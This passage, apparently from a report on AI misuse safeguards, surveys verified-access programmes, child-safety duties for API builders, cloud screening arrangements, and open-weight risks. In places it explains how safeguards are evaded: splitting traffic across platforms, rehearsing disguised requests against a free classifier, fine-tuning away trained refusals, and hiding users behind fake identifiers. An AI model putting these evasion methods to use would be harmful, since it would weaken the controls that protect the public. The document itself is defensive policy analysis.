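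Staff will also need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which adds a second login check that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. Red Team Access already requires this, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic relies on applicants to confirm that they have many of these controls, so a careless firm could claim controls it does not have.

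Stronger login security does not help if an attacker controls an employee's computer or if the employee is the attacker. Anthropic therefore requires data retention so that it can monitor verified users, although customers with an exemption for its strongest models can use the programme with zero data retention. Monitoring is harder here than elsewhere because red teams routinely write exploits, so an attacker's exploits may not stand out. Anthropic would have to notice other changes, such as new targets or unusual working hours.

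### Who stays outside

According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may refuse an organisation if its main business is not cyber defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

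These rules make sense as protection against state-backed attackers, but they judge people partly by where they work. An honest defender in a country whose government can demand access may be refused, no matter how good their evidence is. Meanwhile, a well-funded intelligence agency could set up a front company, wait a year and hire certified testers, which would meet several of the written requirements for a small testing firm.

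The evidence used to verify applicants also favours established organisations. A talented independent researcher can get Defense Access but cannot apply for Red Team Access, even if they are better at finding vulnerabilities than many accredited firms. Anyone Anthropic turns down can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's trusted access and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa reported that on 30 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic launched its programme, OpenAI restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders.

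OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. In September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen its safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

The two companies therefore have much the same arrangement, except that when Astra refuses a request, the user gets no answer, while Fable normally passes the request to a weaker model.

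### Verified access in biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had recently expanded the program when it invited biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos that November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

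Verifying a user's identity is less useful in biology. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner has agreed to an attack, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a new pathogen might infect. The scientist behind the chikungunya grant application described earlier planned to work at a real military research institute. Confirming that the institute existed would not have made the research any safer. Reviewers therefore need to examine the project itself, including which organism it involves and what the changes to it are meant to achieve.

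Mistakes in granting access are also harder to correct in biology than in cybersecurity. If a verified security firm misuses its access, Anthropic can withdraw it and warn the victims, who can disconnect their servers. But a biologist who has learned the last missing step for a weapon still knows it after losing access. It is therefore reasonable to give biologists access more slowly than security staff, even though broad blocking will then harm research for longer.

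### Why child abuse material has no equivalent

Nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a model for child sexual abuse material, so no user would qualify for access through an identity check. An AI company also cannot make the material legal by approving a user.

The closest parallel to verified access in child safety is the British scheme for authorised testing, but it covers only tests of models, and the government grants the permission. Police and child-protection analysts handle real abuse images, but they need tools that identify victims and match files. A company can provide those tools without relaxing any limit on what its models generate.

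## Safeguards when someone other than the developer runs the model

Most of the safeguards described so far work because every request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can read and log the request, block the answer and close the account. The developer has less control when another company builds an application on the model or hosts it in the cloud. It has almost none once it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy.

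### Applications built on a developer's interface

A homework app may send its users' messages to OpenAI or Anthropic for an answer. The AI company still runs the model and its classifiers, but only the app's builder knows who the users are. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hold the builder responsible for what the app's users do.

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says builders of any size must have appropriate safeguards against child exploitation, but does not require any particular tool. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that builders let users report abuse, check uploads against hashes of known CSAM, use classifiers to find new material, and register with NCMEC. Builders should also decide in advance who will handle urgent cases.

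A builder can easily choose the wrong tool. OpenAI's Moderation API has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it covers only text, so an app that relies on it to screen photographs would miss abuse images. OpenAI warns that the service is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. Hash matching requires both matching software and a list of known hashes, and some suppliers provide only one of them.

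The AI company also looks for CSAM, so both companies may detect the same upload. The builder's report will often be more useful to the police, because the builder may have the user's email address, device and network address, while the AI company may know only which business sent the request.

Builders can also offer the models to children, although Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults. Anthropic tells these builders to add safeguards such as age verification, content filters and monitoring, and to disclose that users are talking to an AI. It audits them periodically and may close the accounts of those that ignore its requests. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* calls for age checks where they are legally required or appropriate for the product.

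OpenAI also tells builders to use zero data retention if they process personal data from children under 13. This protects children's privacy, but it means OpenAI has no stored conversations to check for grooming. The builder may then be the only company able to notice a pattern that develops over several weeks.

### Finding one user in a shared account

When thousands of people use an app, the AI company may see all their requests under one customer account. Suppose an app has 100 users with 30 conversations each, and one of them is an attacker. As in the earlier example, the classifier flags 1 per cent of ordinary conversations and 20 per cent of the attacker's. The account will collect about 36 flags, compared with 30 if everyone were harmless. Chance alone would produce 36 or more about one time in six, so the company can learn almost nothing from the total. If it can separate the users,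 it will see one person with about six flags, while most of the others have none.

Builders can make this possible by sending an identifier for each user with every request. Both companies recommend scrambling the identifier with a cryptographic hash so that it does not reveal the user's name or email address. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* makes identifiers optional but says they help the company locate violations more precisely.

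The identifier can also determine whom OpenAI penalises. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can delay one user's answer for extra checks or block only that user. It currently uses such blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

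Identifiers work only if the builder is honest and careful. A reseller that wants to hide its customers can invent a new identifier for every request. Blocked users can also return unless the builder stops them from opening another account. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so mistaken blocks are hard to correct.

### Who screens and enforces on cloud platforms

Large businesses often use Claude or OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. How the developer and the platform divide the work of running safeguards varies by platform, and sometimes by model on the same platform.

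| Model and platform | Who screens the traffic | Who reviews flags and acts on them | What happens to the stored traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's classifiers during the request; Amazon Web Services (AWS) afterwards | AWS | AWS does not share it with Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Google can review prompts and suspend customers | Customers must agree to share it with Anthropic |
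| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic processes it |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | It stays within Microsoft's systems |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the AWS arrangement, and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes Google's. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself.

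Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement apply to its strongest models on every platform. But an attacker can split work between AWS and Google, and Anthropic cannot compare the conversations if the AWS conversations stay with AWS. Anthropic coordinates with its partners on enforcement, so it may learn about a violation without seeing the text it would need to find the same person on another platform.

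Cloud companies also run their own checks for CSAM. AWS may block an image, review it and report it to NCMEC. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that scans images in users' requests but not the model's output. Leaving output unscanned matters little for Claude, which does not produce photorealistic images, but it would be a serious gap for an image generator.

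Open-weight models can get less scrutiny on the same platforms. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models. Microsoft says it has not evaluated the open models it offers in Foundry from the Hugging Face library, and tells customers to run their own safety tests.

### What survives when the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own hardware, change it and pass on copies. Some safeguards are part of the weights, while others are separate software or services that the new operator can leave out.

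| Safeguard | What remains after release |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | The written terms, but the developer cannot see who breaks them |
| Filtered training data | Much of the effect, although further training can restore the missing knowledge |
| Trained refusals | The refusals, until someone removes them |
| Classifiers and hash matching | Only what the operator chooses to run |
| Account monitoring, bans and verified access | Nothing for private copies, because there are no accounts |
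| Fixes for new jailbreaks | Only what operators choose to install |

Trained refusals still help against a casual user who asks for malware and gives up, but they do much less against someone who can fine-tune the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, Jain and colleagues argued that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Fine-tuning can remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything dangerous.

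### Filtering dangerous biology from training data

Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models gain most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach to biological threats on models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the models still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (roughly 2,500 books) of text related to biological threats.

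The result is encouraging, but the attack required little computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the attack took about 12 billion billion operations in total. One high-end AI chip could do this in about nine hours. A well-funded group could therefore train for much longer than the researchers did, though it would also need suitable text.

Filtering may be harder to undo if training also suppresses what the model learns about the unwanted subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training data, then interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting text on that subject. Medical research papers stood in for the unwanted material. With a billion-parameter model, an attacker trying to match an unfiltered model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as they needed after filtering alone.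 Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models grew.

These models are much smaller than many open models that people already use, such as gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models. This suggests that filtering will not simply stop working at a larger scale, but gpt-oss-120b is more than 60 times the size of the largest model in that work.

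Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. When researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes, some of its dual-use abilities improved. They could not tell how much protection the filtering still gave, because nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have performed without it.

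Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it gets later. A model that never learned a laboratory method may still be able to find it on the web or follow it from a document that someone provides.

False positives do less harm in filtering training data than in live screening. Amazon removed some harmless files from its training data as suspected CSAM, but they were a tiny part of a collection of billions. A broad filter could do more damage in biology, because it would remove some knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Filtering is harder still in cybersecurity, because much of the skill needed to write an exploit comes from ordinary programming.

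### How the harms depend on the lag behind closed models

People already use open image models to make child abuse material. Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* describes offenders who fine-tune models and redistribute them as abuse generators, sometimes selling them openly. The original developer cannot see or stop this. Better safeguards on the next closed model will not help, because the existing generators are good enough for offenders' purposes. Preventing this harm depends much more on cleaning training data before release, removing the generators from websites and prosecuting those who supply them.

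In biology and cybersecurity, the main concern is what open models will soon be able to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible through fine-tuning before releasing it in August 2025. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges.

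The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. OpenAI dates o3 to April 2025, so gpt-oss was at least three and a half months behind on these tests. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so roughly the same minimum lag applies to the best open models of that time. The true lag may have been much longer and may have changed since.

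If open models trail closed ones by four months, they would have matched the June 2026 abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by October 2026. With a lag of a year, they would do so in June 2027. Strong safeguards on a closed model therefore delay attackers' access to an ability, but do not prevent it permanently if others release comparable weights.

This time is useful in cybersecurity because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an open one. In biology, governments and suppliers could use the time to extend DNA screening, but no software update can protect people from a new pathogen.

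### Free classifiers as a partial substitute

An operator who wants to prevent misuse can add a free classifier, such as Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, to an open model. AWS lists gpt-oss-safeguard among its models. OpenAI recommends Coop, a free review tool that helps companies examine flagged content and report CSAM to NCMEC.

A company that runs a public chatbot has good reasons to use such tools, including its legal duties, business customers and reputation. A small firm can use them instead of building its own classifier. But the availability of a classifier does not show how many operators use it, keep it updated or have people check its flags.

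Someone who runs a model to do harm can leave the classifier out. Attackers may also benefit from a freely available classifier, because they can practise against their own copy until a disguised request gets past it, then send that request to a service that uses the same classifier. Freely available classifiers are therefore useful to honest operators but cannot replace safeguards built into the model's weights.

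### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits that closed models cannot fully match. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can repeat experiments on the same weights, and they need access to a model's internal state to build the probes described earlier. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer withdraws it, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 cut off all its users at once. Independent security researchers who do not qualify for verified access can work with an open model.

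Open release can also add little harm if comparable weights are already public. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

The weakness of this argument is that small steps add up. If each of ten releases is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the final model is about 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded the first release, even though no single developer made a large difference. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also checking whether a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss reached its High threshold, which stays the same when competitors release better models.

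Open release is therefore easiest to justify for a model that stays below a fixed danger threshold even after experts have tried to make it more dangerous. Above that threshold, the developer needs much stronger evidence, because it cannot recall the weights if its judgement is wrong. Developers of image models should also test whether fine-tuning can make the model generate child sexual abuse images, since the biological and cyber thresholds do not cover that harm.
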